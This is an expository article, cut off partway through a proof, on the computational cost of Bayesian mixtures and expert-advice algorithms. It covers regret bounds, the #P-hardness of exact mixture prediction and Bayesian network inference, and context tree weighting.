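# The computational cost of Bayesian mixtures and expert aggregation over huge hypothesis classes

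## What does averaging over many hypotheses buy, and what must be computed?

A Bayesian mixture predicts the next observation by averaging the forecasts of many hypotheses, with most of the weight on those that looked plausible at the outset and have predicted well since. Prediction with expert advice, a closely related method from computer science, also combines weighted forecasts, but it doesn't require believing that any of the experts is right. Both methods are guaranteed to do almost as well as the best hypothesis in the collection, even though nobody can identify it beforehand. The shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

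Computing the average directly means visiting every hypothesis, so the work grows with the number of hypotheses rather than with its logarithm. Collections such as all routes through a network, or all programs up to a given length, have exponentially many members. When such a collection is large, the direct method is infeasible, even if the logarithm of its size is manageable.

### The prediction game

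In each round, the learner makes a prediction, perhaps after seeing side information. Then the outcome appears, and a *loss function* turns the prediction and outcome into a number that is small when the prediction was good. A *hypothesis* is a rule that predicts the next observation. It is usually called an *expert* when no one claims that any of the rules is true.

Without a set of hypotheses to compare a learner against, we can't guarantee anything about how well it predicts, because an adversary who knows its rule for guessing bits can reveal the opposite bit every time. Thomas Cover observed this in 1965, and *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) starts from his observation. The theory therefore fixes a class of $N$ hypotheses. The *realizable* case assumes that some hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly or generated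 them, while the *agnostic* case doesn't assume this.

Pooling helps even in the realizable case, where one of the $N$ hypotheses is never wrong. Suppose the predictions are yes or no. One simple strategy is to pick any hypothesis that fits the data so far and use it until it fails. Each mistake eliminates at least one hypothesis, but Wu and colleagues give a class on which this strategy can eliminate them one at a time, making about $N$ mistakes. A majority vote among the surviving hypotheses makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. For $N = 2^{100}$, that is 100 mistakes instead of roughly $10^{30}$. However, the vote requires counting the survivors on each side.

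A single noisy observation can eliminate the best hypothesis and make both strategies fail. In the agnostic case it therefore makes sense to measure *regret*, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best hypothesis in hindsight. Following whichever hypothesis has the best record so far does not keep regret small. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a counterexample with two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. If ties go to 0 and the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, the learner is wrong in every round, while the better expert is wrong in only half of them.

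### The Bayesian mixture

Each hypothesis now gives probabilities. The standard loss for a probability forecast is *log loss*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If an event occurs, a forecast of 0.7 for it has a log loss of 0.36, and a forecast of 0.01 has a log loss of 4.6.

The learner starts with a *prior*, a weight $w(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$, with the weights summing to 1. After each observation it multiplies every weight by the probability its hypothesis assigned to that observation, then divides by the total so that they again sum to 1. The result is the *posterior*. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a coin, one that it is fair and one that it lands heads 80% of the time, each with prior weight one half. The mixture's first forecast for heads is 0.65. If heads comes up, the biased-coin hypothesis has posterior weight $0.4/0.65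 \approx 0.615$, and the forecast for heads on the next toss rises to about 0.685.

Over a whole sequence $y = y_1, \dots, y_T$ these forecasts multiply together to

$$M(y) = \sum_h w(h)\,h(y),$$

where $h(y)$ is the probability that $h$ gives to the entire sequence. The guarantee takes three lines:

$$M(y) \ge w(h)\,h(y) \quad \text{for every } h, \text{ since no term of the sum is negative;}$$

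$$-\ln M(y) \le -\ln h(y) + \ln\frac{1}{w(h)};$$

$$\text{excess loss of the mixture over } h \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w(h)}.$$

With equal prior weights, the right-hand side is $\ln N$. The bound does not require the data to be random, and it does not grow with $T$. For example, a learner with $2^{100}$ equally weighted hypotheses has a total loss at most 69.3 nats (100 bits) higher than that of the best hypothesis.

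If one of the hypotheses generated the data, the bound also limits how far the mixture's forecasts can be from the true probabilities. The expected excess log loss in each round is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of this gap. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that the expected sum of these divergences over all rounds is at most $\ln N$. Because this limit does not grow with the number of rounds, the forecasts must approach the true probabilities.

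Unequal priors let the class be infinite. If the hypothesis that turns out to predict well has prior weight $2^{-k}$, the mixture's total log loss is at most $k$ bits more than that hypothesis's, however many others are in the class. Solomonoff's universal prior uses unequal weights to cover all programs.

### Exponential weights

Log loss is special, and many problems come with some other loss. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, describe a gambler who splits a fixed stake among friends before each race and wants to finish the season nearly as well off as if the luckiest friend had placed every bet. Their algorithm, Hedge, is the standard form of exponential weights. It starts from prior weights, and after $t$ rounds it gives expert $i$ the weight

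$$w_t(i) = w_0(i)\,e^{-\eta L_t(i)},$$

where $L_t(i)$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta > 0$, the learning rate, sets how sharply the weights react to losses. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives probabilities. The learner follows an expert drawn with those probabilities, so its expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the experts' losses.

Assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the prior is uniform. The proof watches one number, the total weight $W_t = \sum_i w_t(i)$, which starts at 1. In a single round it shrinks by the factor

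$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta X}\big],$$

where $X$ is the loss of the randomly drawn expert. An inequality of Hoeffding's for bounded random variables puts the logarithm of this factor at no more than $-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \eta^2/8$. Adding up over $T$ rounds gives

$$\ln W_T \le -\eta \cdot (\text{learner's expected loss}) + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}.$$

But $W_T$ cannot be smaller than the weight of the best expert alone, so $\ln W_T \ge -\ln N - \eta L_{\text{best}}$. Put the two inequalities together, divide by $\eta$, and

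$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is large when $\eta$ is small, because the learner is slow to abandon bad experts, and the second is large when $\eta$ is large, because the learner reacts too strongly to chance differences in the experts' losses. Their sum is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives regret of at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a simpler inequality that gives $\eta T/2$ for the second term, so its bound for the same algorithm is twice as large.

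The Bayesian mixture is the case of log loss with $\eta = 1$. A hypothesis's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the data, so $e^{-L_t(h)}$ is that probability, and multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior up to normalisation. The proof is also simpler, because under log loss the total weight is multiplied each round by the probability the mixture gave to the outcome. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore unnecessary, and the $\eta T/8$ term vanishes. Van der Hoeven (2021), in *The many faces of online learning*, uses the term "mixability gap" for the per-round quantity that the inequality otherwise bounds, which is zero for log loss.

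Some other losses share most of this advantage. Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of $(\ln N)/\alpha$, again with no dependence on $T$, whenever $e^{-\alpha \cdot \text{loss}}$ is a concave function of the prediction and the learner predicts with the weighted average. The constant $\alpha$ is 1 for log loss and $1/4$ for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) extends the bound to a general prior, as with the mixture, and gives regret of at most $(1/\alpha)\ln(1/\pi_i)$ against expert $i$, where $\pi_i$ is the expert's prior weight.

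### Accuracy and cost for $2^{100}$ experts

With $N = 2^{100}$ experts (so $\ln N \approx 69.3$), losses between 0 and 1, and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.235 and the regret bound is about 589. The learner's average loss per round is therefore at most about 0.059 higher than the best expert's, even though it started with no information about which of the roughly $10^{30}$ experts would be best.

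That is a worst-case figure. If the best expert has a small total loss, Freund and Schapire have a sharper bound, $\sqrt{2\tilde{L}\ln N} + \ln N$, where $\tilde{L}$ is a limit, known in advance, on the best expert's loss. With $\tilde{L} = 100$ it comes to about 187. In general, however, a better algorithm can improve little on the worst-case bound. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice*, show that every learner has some loss sequence on which its regret is nearly as large as that bound. They set all the losses by fair coin flips, so the learner can expect to lose half the rounds whatever it does, while the luckiest of $N$ experts does better by chance. For the numbers above, their formula gives a lower bound of about 290, and the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound approaches 1 as $N$ and $T$ grow.

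Their adversary sets each expert's losses separately, which is impossible when experts share parts (two routes that use the same road share its delay). *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) reports that Hedge's $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ rate is still close to the best achievable for all such combinatorial classes.

The direct method keeps one weight per expert and updates all of them each round, which takes about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ multiplications. A machine that did $10^{18}$ multiplications a second would need about 40,000 years for one round, even ignoring the problem of storing the weights. Adding one more yes/no choice to the description of an expert doubles $N$, which doubles the work but raises the regret bound only from 589 to 592. Freund and Schapire's description of their bound as "reasonable even for a very large number of strategies" is fair, but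 it does not apply to the running time. Hazan and Koren (2015) make the same contrast in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, where regret scales with $\log N$ but computation scales with $N$, which is often exponentially large in applications.

### Three different tasks

Prediction with $2^{100}$ experts may be feasible, because "running the mixture" can mean three things that differ considerably in difficulty.

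One is to *compute the normalising sum*,

$$Z_t = \sum_h w(h)\,e^{-\eta L_t(h)}.$$

Each term usually takes little computation, since it only requires running one hypothesis over the data, but the number of terms makes the sum difficult. Under log loss with $\eta = 1$, the mixture's forecasts depend only on this sum. The forecast for a possible next outcome is the sum with that outcome added to the data, divided by the sum without it. For the coin, two heads in a row have mixture probability 0.445 and one head has 0.65, so the forecast of a second head after the first is $0.445/0.65$, the 0.685 found earlier. The sum can also be recovered from the forecasts, because multiplying the mixture's successive forecasts for the outcomes that occurred cancels everything except the final sum. A fast procedure for the exact forecasts would therefore also give a fast procedure for the sum, and for some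 classes computing the sum is as hard as the hardest counting problems.

A learner with bounded losses only needs to *draw one hypothesis from the posterior*. The regret bound of the previous pages holds in expectation for a learner that follows a single random draw each round, provided the adversary cannot see the draw before fixing the outcome. Drawing does not obviously require computing the sum, because the sum cancels in the ratio of two hypotheses' weights. But a learner that can compute the sum over any part of the class can use it to draw a hypothesis. It splits the class in half, chooses a half with probability proportional to its total weight, and repeats within that half, reaching one of $2^{100}$ hypotheses in 100 steps.

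For log loss, however, a single randomly drawn hypothesis is a poor substitute for the average. If the drawn hypothesis gave probability zero to what happened, the loss is infinite, whereas the mixture's loss stays finite as long as some hypothesis with positive weight gave the outcome positive probability. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, the mixture averages the forecasts before taking the loss, so it benefits from the curvature of log loss or square loss and has regret of order $\ln N$. The random draw averages the losses instead, and its general guarantee is of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$.

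The least demanding task is only to predict well, which means achieving small regret by any method. The learner does not have to track the posterior, or even predict as any hypothesis in the class would. A learner whose predictions can differ from those of every hypothesis in the class is called *improper*. The mixture is an example, because an average of hypotheses may not be in the class.

Gradient descent shows how far this freedom can go. Suppose the hypotheses are all vectors of $d$ real numbers, an uncountable class, and the loss is convex in the vector. Exponential weights on that loss generally has no closed form, but a learner can replace each round's loss with its tangent at the current prediction. Because a convex function lies above its tangents, small regret on the tangents implies small regret on the true losses. Van der Hoeven shows that if the learner starts from a Gaussian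 prior and runs exponential weights on the tangents, the weights remain Gaussian with the same spread, and their mean moves by exactly one step of gradient descent each round. The learner stores $d$ numbers and never computes the posterior for the true losses. Its regret against a vector $u$ depends on the distance from the starting point to $u$ and on the size of the gradients, but not on the number of hypotheses.

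A proof that the normalising sum is intractable therefore rules out computing the exact mixture efficiently under log loss, but another learner might still match the mixture's regret in reasonable time. Ruling that out requires an argument about every efficient learner, including those that never compute an average.

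## Why can the exact average be intractable?

A sum of $2^{100}$ terms is too long to compute one term at a time, but it can still be tractable if it has a shortcut. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to $N$ equals $N(N+1)/2$, however large $N$ is, and some hypothesis classes have shortcuts too. Computer scientists argue that a class has no shortcut by showing that one would also solve problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

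### Searching and counting

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of its input size. P is the class of yes/no problems that polynomial-time algorithms solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a proof checkable in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick because it means looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every group of 300. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

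The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions when each solution is easy to check. A *#P-hard* problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. It is also NP-hard, because anyone who can count the solutions can tell whether there are any. Nobody knows whether a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for counting them exactly.

Results of this kind are conditional. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that whether P equals NP was still unresolved in early December 2026, although most computer scientists believe that the two differ. They add that even a proof of P = NP might not supply an algorithm fast enough to use.

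A related result about counting now holds without any assumption. The *permanent* of an $n \times n$ matrix is a sum of $n!$ products, each taking one entry from every row and column. The normalising sum for a class of permutations can have this form. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. An algorithm that works on the binary digits of the numbers might still be faster, so P versus NP remains open.

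### A mixture that counts

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be variables that are each true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* joins literals with "or", such as ($x_1$ or not-$x_2$ or $x_5$). A formula joins clauses with "and". Deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause is the standard NP-hard problem, and counting the assignments that do is #P-hard.

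Now let each of the $2^n$ assignments be a hypothesis, with prior weight $2^{-n}$. In every round the learner sees a clause and labels it "true" or "false". A hypothesis predicts "true" if its assignment satisfies the clause, so running one hypothesis takes almost no time.

Suppose the learner sees all the clauses of a formula $F$, each with the label "true". A hypothesis keeps its weight if it satisfies every clause and otherwise drops to zero, so the posterior is uniform over the satisfying assignments, and the total weight left is

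$$M = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments of } F}{2^n}.$$

The product of the mixture's forecasts is $M$. With three variables and the clauses ($x_1$ or $x_2$), (not-$x_1$ or $x_3$) and (not-$x_2$ or not-$x_3$), the number of assignments that satisfy every clause so far falls from 8 to 6, then 4, then 2. The forecasts for "true" are $6/8$, $4/6$ and $2/4$. Their product is $1/4$, and multiplying by 8 gives the number of satisfying assignments, 2. If a formula has no satisfying assignment, one of the forecasts is 0. A polynomial-time algorithm for the exact forecasts would therefore count satisfying assignments in polynomial time, so exact prediction with this mixture is #P-hard.

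Rough forecasts would be nearly as useful. Adding the clause ($x_1$ or $x_3$) to the example leaves one satisfying assignment, in which $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true and $x_2$ is false. The mixture's forecasts for the one-literal clauses $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are now 1, 0 and 1. If an approximation is off by less than $1/2$, rounding it gives the right answer, so $n$ such forecasts give the solution. Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that knowing a formula has at most one solution doesn't make satisfiability easy. Their randomised method adds constraints that often enough leave a satisfiable formula with exactly one solution.

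The prediction game also works without the promise. Suppose every forecast has an error below $1/2$. If the forecast for $x_1$ is at least $1/2$, the true probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes $x_1$ true. If the forecast is below $1/2$, the true probability is below one, so some satisfying assignment makes $x_1$ false. We then add the corresponding one-literal clause to the data, request a forecast for $x_2$, and continue. After $n$ forecasts, the added clauses specify a satisfying assignment if the formula has one.

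### Exact and approximate inference in Bayesian networks

The same difficulty affects *Bayesian networks*, the most widely used language for large probabilistic models. A Bayesian network has an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every setting of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. In a small medical example from *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990), a brain tumour has probability 20% if the patient has metastatic cancer. *Inference* means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others. Each joint setting of the unobserved variables acts as a hypothesis, and inference averages over all of them.

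Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Chavez and Cooper explain that deciding whether a variable has a nonzero probability of being true is as hard as satisfiability, and that computing the probability is #P-hard. The University of Washington's *CSE 573 Assignment 4* asks students to prove the #P result by building a network from a formula. One construction makes each of the formula's $n$ variables $x_i$ a fair coin flip, adds a node for each clause, and combines the clause nodes through a chain of "and" nodes. The chain keeps the probability tables small, since a single "and" node with $m$ parents would need a table with $2^m$ rows. The last node is true with probability equal to the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$.

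Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended the result to approximation in 1993. They proved that estimating a conditional probability is NP-hard whether the permitted error is a fixed amount below $1/2$ or a fixed ratio (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). The limit is $1/2$ because the answer $1/2$ is never further off than that. Randomised algorithms don't help either, unless they can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

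Conditioning makes a fixed error hard to achieve. With nothing observed, about 10,000 random assignments are enough to estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a formula to within one percentage point, 95% of the time. But that estimate can't distinguish a share of zero from a share of $2^{-100}$, and conditioning on the formula being true means dividing by that share.

Finding a hypothesis that fits the data can be trivial even when averaging is hard. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proves that counting satisfying assignments remains intractable for monotone formulas, which contain no negations, even with very short clauses. Setting every variable to true satisfies any such formula, so a learner that needs only one consistent hypothesis can find it immediately. Roth also shows that approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted formulas in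 the paper.

Approximation helps a learner that has a fast satisfiability solver. Chakraborty et al. argue in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that, with such a solver, only one kind of relaxation provably makes counting easier, which is to allow both an error of up to a fixed ratio and a small chance of failure.

Restricting the probabilities can also make approximate inference tractable. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace the hardness to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. According to Huggins, their randomised algorithm approximates the answer in polynomial time if changing the settings of a variable's parents never changes the probability of any of its values by more than a factor polynomial in the size of the network.

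This helps less when the learner has a long record of data. Suppose the labels in the clause game are wrong 10% of the time, so that the ratio is only 9, and the learner sees every clause of a satisfiable formula $n$ times with the label "true". An assignment that violates a clause then has at most $9^{-n}$ times the weight of a satisfying one. There are fewer than $2^n$ violating assignments, so their total weight is less than $(2/9)^n$ times that of a single satisfying assignment, and the posterior is again almost uniform over the satisfying assignments. A guarantee based on moderate probabilities can therefore hold only for a limited number of observations, unless randomised algorithms can solve satisfiability efficiently.

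### An easy learner for the same class

A simple algorithm predicts the clause labels well. It starts with a list of all $2n$ literals, and predicts "true" if the clause contains a literal on the list and "false" otherwise. After a mistake, it deletes all the clause's literals from the list.

Assume that some assignment $a$ gives every label correctly. At the start, the list contains all $n$ literals that are true under $a$. As long as it does, a prediction of "false" is right, because none of the clause's literals is on the list and so none is true under $a$. The learner can therefore make a mistake only by predicting "true" when the label is "false". Every literal in the clause is then false under $a$, and at least one of them is on the list. Each mistake deletes at least one of the $n$ false literals and none of the true ones, so the list keeps all the true literals and the learner makes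 at most $n$ mistakes.

A majority vote over all $2^n$ hypotheses has the same mistake bound, $\log_2 2^n = n$, but it requires counting assignments, whereas this learner only looks up the literals in the clause. The learner makes no mistakes on the data that made the mixture #P-hard, where every label is "true". It is improper, because at the start it predicts "true" for both $x_1$ and not-$x_1$, which no assignment does.

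With a small change, the learner can forecast probabilities. It gives "true" a probability of $1 - n/T$ when the clause contains a listed literal, and 0 otherwise. For $n = 100$ and $T = 10{,}000$, its total log loss is at most about 560, compared with a bound of 69.3 for the mixture and a loss of 6,931 for always forecasting one half. The bound for these easily computed forecasts is several times the mixture's, but the gap grows only with the logarithm of $T/n$.

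The hardness of computing a mixture is therefore not evidence that prediction is hard. The easy learner depends on perfect labels, however, because one wrong label can delete a literal that the best assignment needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) notes that many natural supervised learning problems are easy in the realizable case and intractable in the agnostic one. Arguments that rule out every efficient learner may instead rest on cryptography or on the presumed difficulty of certain random problems.

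### Postponing the computation

Such arguments need a stricter definition of "efficient" than polynomial running time in each round and average regret that tends to zero. A learner could meet both requirements by predicting arbitrarily for the first $2^n$ rounds while storing the data, then running exponential weights over all $2^n$ hypotheses. By then the record would be so long that visiting every hypothesis would take time polynomial in the record's length. The learner's average regret tends to zero for any fixed $n$, but with $n = 100$ it predicts arbitrarily for about $10^{30}$ rounds.

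This is Pitt's delaying trick, named after the computer scientist Leonard Pitt. Kosoy and Pathak cite it as the reason for a stricter definition, which is standard for online learning. An efficient learner must run in time polynomial in $T$ and in the size $n$ of the problem's description, and its regret must be at most

$$\text{poly}(n)\; T^{1-\alpha} \quad \text{for some constant } \alpha > 0.$$

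The average regret is then at most $\text{poly}(n)/T^{\alpha}$, which falls below any chosen level after a number of rounds polynomial in $n$. Ordinary exponential weights meets the regret requirement with $\alpha = 1/2$. The delayed learner fails it because at $T = 2^n$ its regret can still be proportional to $T$, which for large $n$ exceeds any polynomial in $n$ times $2^{(1-\alpha)n}$.

The trick comes from an older theory of learning, *identification in the limit*, which originally had no efficiency requirement. The survey *Efficiency in the identification in the limit learning paradigm* reports that the best way to add one was still an open problem nearly fifty years after the theory was introduced in 1967.

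Under the stricter definition, NP-hardness can rule out learners as well as mixtures. In online sparse linear regression, the learner sees only a few features of each example and competes with the best linear rule that uses a few features. In *Online Sparse Linear Regression*, Foster, Kale and Karloff (2016) give a slow algorithm with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. They also prove that no learner running in polynomial time per round achieves regret of $T^{1-\delta}$ for any constant $\delta > 0$, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. The related offline problem, finding a sparse solution to a system of linear equations, is NP-hard. A learner with regret of $T^{1-\delta}$ would get close to the best sparse rule in polynomially many rounds, soon enough to help solve the offline problem, whereas one whose regret was merely sublinear might need exponentially many.

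Restricting the data can also remove this barrier. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Online Sparse Linear Regression with Improved Regret Bound* (2025) describes an earlier polynomial-time algorithm by Kale and colleagues whose regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The algorithm assumes restricted isometry, which roughly means that no small group of features is close to redundant.

### Are minds approximately Bayesian?

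Cognitive scientists have argued over what these results mean for human thought. Bayesian models of how people see, learn language and guess one another's goals often predict behaviour well in small experiments. But the calculations in many of these models are NP-hard in general, and people cope in seconds with situations far more complicated than those in the experiments. Defenders of the models commonly reply that the mind only approximates the calculation, perhaps by sampling or by settling for a good enough answer.

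Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij object in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation is usually intractable as well. For example, finding the most probable explanation of some observations is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability is at least $q$, for any fixed $q$ between 0 and 1. Approximation doesn't help in the clause game when a formula has only one satisfying assignment, because that assignment has posterior probability 1 and all the others have 0, so no other assignment is close to the maximum.

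They accept that minds approximate, and that sampling programs often run fast and perform well. But they argue that such programs do so only on some inputs, whereas modellers usually claim that their models cover all of them. A modeller therefore has to say which inputs are easy. For instance, the most probable explanation is easy to compute when the network has bounded *treewidth*, a measure that is low when connections are mostly local.

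Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, describe a case where combining approximation with restricted inputs works. Some variables in a network need explaining, and others are unobserved but may matter. The goal is to find the explanation that is most probable under the largest number of settings of the unobserved variables. Their algorithm picks a random setting, finds the best explanation for it, repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. Each repetition takes time of order $c^w n$ for a network of treewidth $w$ with $n$ variables that each have $c$ possible values. With 1,000 two-valued variables, that is about 32,000 steps at treewidth 5 and about $10^{18}$ at treewidth 50.

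The number of samples needed depends on how often the settings agree on the best explanation. If one explanation is best in 90% of them, a vote of 11 samples picks the wrong one about 3 times in 10,000. If two explanations are almost tied, the vote may need exponentially many samples, even when treewidth is low. The algorithm therefore needs both low treewidth and broad agreement among the settings.

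Whether human beliefs meet these conditions is much less certain than the mathematics. Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that low treewidth helps machine-learning systems avoid overfitting, and that human learners probably avoid overfitting too. They know of no study that directly confirms the second condition, although some theoretical work suggests it holds. Their logical objection seems right, because approximating a hard calculation doesn't by itself make it easy.

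People might also predict well without approximating the posterior at all. After seeing the four example clauses labelled "true", the mixture gives the clause $x_2$ probability 0 of being "true", while the learner with the list of literals still predicts "true". That forecast is as far from the posterior as possible, yet the learner has the same mistake bound as a vote over every hypothesis. Such a learner could account for people's good predictions, but not for their performance on tasks that require naming the most probable explanation.

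## How does context tree weighting average over all tree models exactly?

*Context tree weighting* computes the exact Bayesian mixture over an enormous class of models that predict each symbol in a sequence from the recent ones. With binary symbols and a memory of up to 10 of them, it averages over about $2^{602}$ models, yet each new symbol changes the stored numbers at only 11 points in the tree. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) presents it as a method of data compression, where better forecasts give shorter files. Context tree weighting later became the environment model in an approximation to AIXI, an idealised agent built on Solomonoff's prior.

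### Tree sources

A *tree source* generates each symbol with probabilities that depend on the last few symbols, and the number of symbols that matter can vary. In an example from Willems and colleagues, the probability of a 1 is 0.1 if the last symbol was a 1, whatever came earlier. If the last symbol was a 0, the probability of a 1 is 0.3 when the last two symbols were 10 and 0.5 when they were 00.

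The strings 1, 10 and 00 are the leaves of a binary tree. Its root is the empty string, and each step away from the root adds the symbol one place further into the past. Every past ends in exactly one of the leaves, and that leaf determines the forecast. A general Markov chain with a memory of 10 binary symbols needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each possible string of 10 symbols, whereas a tree source needs only one per leaf.

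A tree of depth at most $D$ is either a single leaf or a root with two subtrees of depth at most $D-1$. The number of trees is therefore

$$N_D = N_{D-1}^2 + 1, \qquad N_0 = 1.$$

This gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees for depths 1 to 5, and about $2^{602}$ for depth 10. Each extra level roughly squares the number of trees. Each leaf also has an unknown probability between 0 and 1, so every tree covers a continuum of hypotheses. The mixture has to average over both the trees and these probabilities.

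### One calculation at each node

The algorithm works on a single complete tree of depth $D$, whose nodes are all the binary strings of up to $D$ symbols. For $D = 10$, the tree has 2,047 nodes. Each node $s$ stores $a_s$, the number of times a 0 has followed the string $s$, and $b_s$, the number of times a 1 has followed it. It also stores two probabilities computed from these counts.

One of these, $P_e(s)$, is the probability of the symbols that followed $s$ if $s$ is a leaf. Those symbols are then like flips of a coin with an unknown probability $\theta$ of landing 1. The *Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator* is the Bayesian mixture over all values of $\theta$, with a prior that puts somewhat more weight near 0 and 1:

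$$P_e(a,b) = \int_0^1 \frac{(1-\theta)^a\,\theta^b}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}\,d\theta.$$

After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. We can compute $P_e$ by multiplying the successive forecasts, without evaluating the integral numerically. For three zeros in a row, $P_e$ is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac56 = 0.3125$.

The other stored number is the weighted probability $P_w(s)$. At depth $D$ it equals $P_e(s)$, and at every other node it is

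$$P_w(s) = \tfrac12 P_e(s) + \tfrac12 P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s),$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the string $s$ with one older symbol added in front. The first term treats $s$ as a leaf, and the second splits it into two longer strings.

Each new symbol changes only the $D+1$ nodes for the strings that came immediately before it, one of each length from 0 to $D$. The algorithm updates these nodes from the longest string to the root, so the total work for $T$ symbols is proportional to $T(D+1)$. Willems and colleagues point out that this count treats each multiplication as one step, although exact fractions need more digits as the data accumulate.

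Suppose $D = 1$, the symbol before the data is 1, and the data are 010101. Every 0 follows a 1, and every 1 follows a 0.

| Node | Zeros, ones | $P_e$ | $P_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 1 | 3, 0 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| root | 3, 3 | 0.0049 | 0.0513 |

Without the split, the data look like six flips of one coin with three heads, and their probability is 0.0049. With the split, the probability is $0.3125^2 = 0.0977$. The mixture probability is the average of the two, 0.0513. The split tree's posterior weight is $0.0977/(0.0977+0.0049) = 0.952$.

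Adding a 0 to the data changes the root's value to 0.0439, so the forecast of a 0 as the next symbol is $0.0439/0.0513 = 0.857$. Papageorgiou and Kontoyiannis (2022), in *Posterior Representations for Bayesian Context Trees*, derive another way to compute the forecast. All trees in which the same string is the current leaf make the same forecast, so $2^{602}$ trees of depth up to 10 can make at most 11 different forecasts. The mixture's forecast is the average of these, weighted by the posterior probability that each of the 11 strings is the leaf. In the small example, the leaf 1 has posterior probability 0.952 and forecasts a 0 with probability 0.875, and the undivided root has posterior probability 0.048 and forecasts a 0 with probability 0.5, so the average is $0.952 \times 0.875 + 0.048 \times 0.5 = 0.857$.

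### Why the root holds the whole mixture

The halves in the recursion define a prior over trees. Starting at the root, flip a fair coin at each node to decide whether to stop there or split, and always stop at depth $D$. A tree $S$ with $|S|$ leaves has $|S|-1$ splits, so its prior weight is $2^{-\Gamma_D(S)}$, where

$$\Gamma_D(S) = |S| - 1 + (\text{number of leaves above depth } D).$$

With a depth limit of 3, the tree with leaves 1, 10 and 00 has two splits and three stops, so its prior weight is $2^{-5}$. If we write 1 for a split and 0 for a stop, we can describe this tree in five bits, as 11000. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, as in Solomonoff's prior over programs.

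The recursion computes the average over this prior. More precisely, for a node $s$ with $k$ levels below it,

$$P_w(s) = \sum_{U} 2^{-\Gamma_k(U)} \prod_{u \in U} P_e(us),$$

where $U$ runs over all trees of depth at most $k$ that could grow from $s$, and $us$ is the string $s$ with the older symbols $u$ in front.

The proof is by induction on $k$. If $k = 0$, the only tree is a single leaf with weight 1, and both sides equal $P_e(s)$. Now assume that the formula holds with $k-1$ levels. A tree growing from $s$ with $k$ levels available may be a single leaf, which has weight $\tfrac12$ and contributes $\tfrac12 P_e(s)$. Otherwise it consists of a split, a subtree $U_0$ below $0s$ and a subtree $U_1$ below $1s$. Its cost is $\Gamma_k(U) = 1 + \Gamma_{k-1}(U_0) + \Gamma_{k-1}(U_1)$, and its leaves are those of the two subtrees. The sum over all such trees is therefore

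$$\tfrac12 \Big(\sum_{U_0} 2^{-\Gamma_{k-1}(U_0)} \prod_{u \in U_0} P_e(u0s)\Big)\Big(\sum_{U_1} 2^{-\Gamma_{k-1}(U_1)} \prod_{u \in U_1} P_e(u1s)\Big),$$

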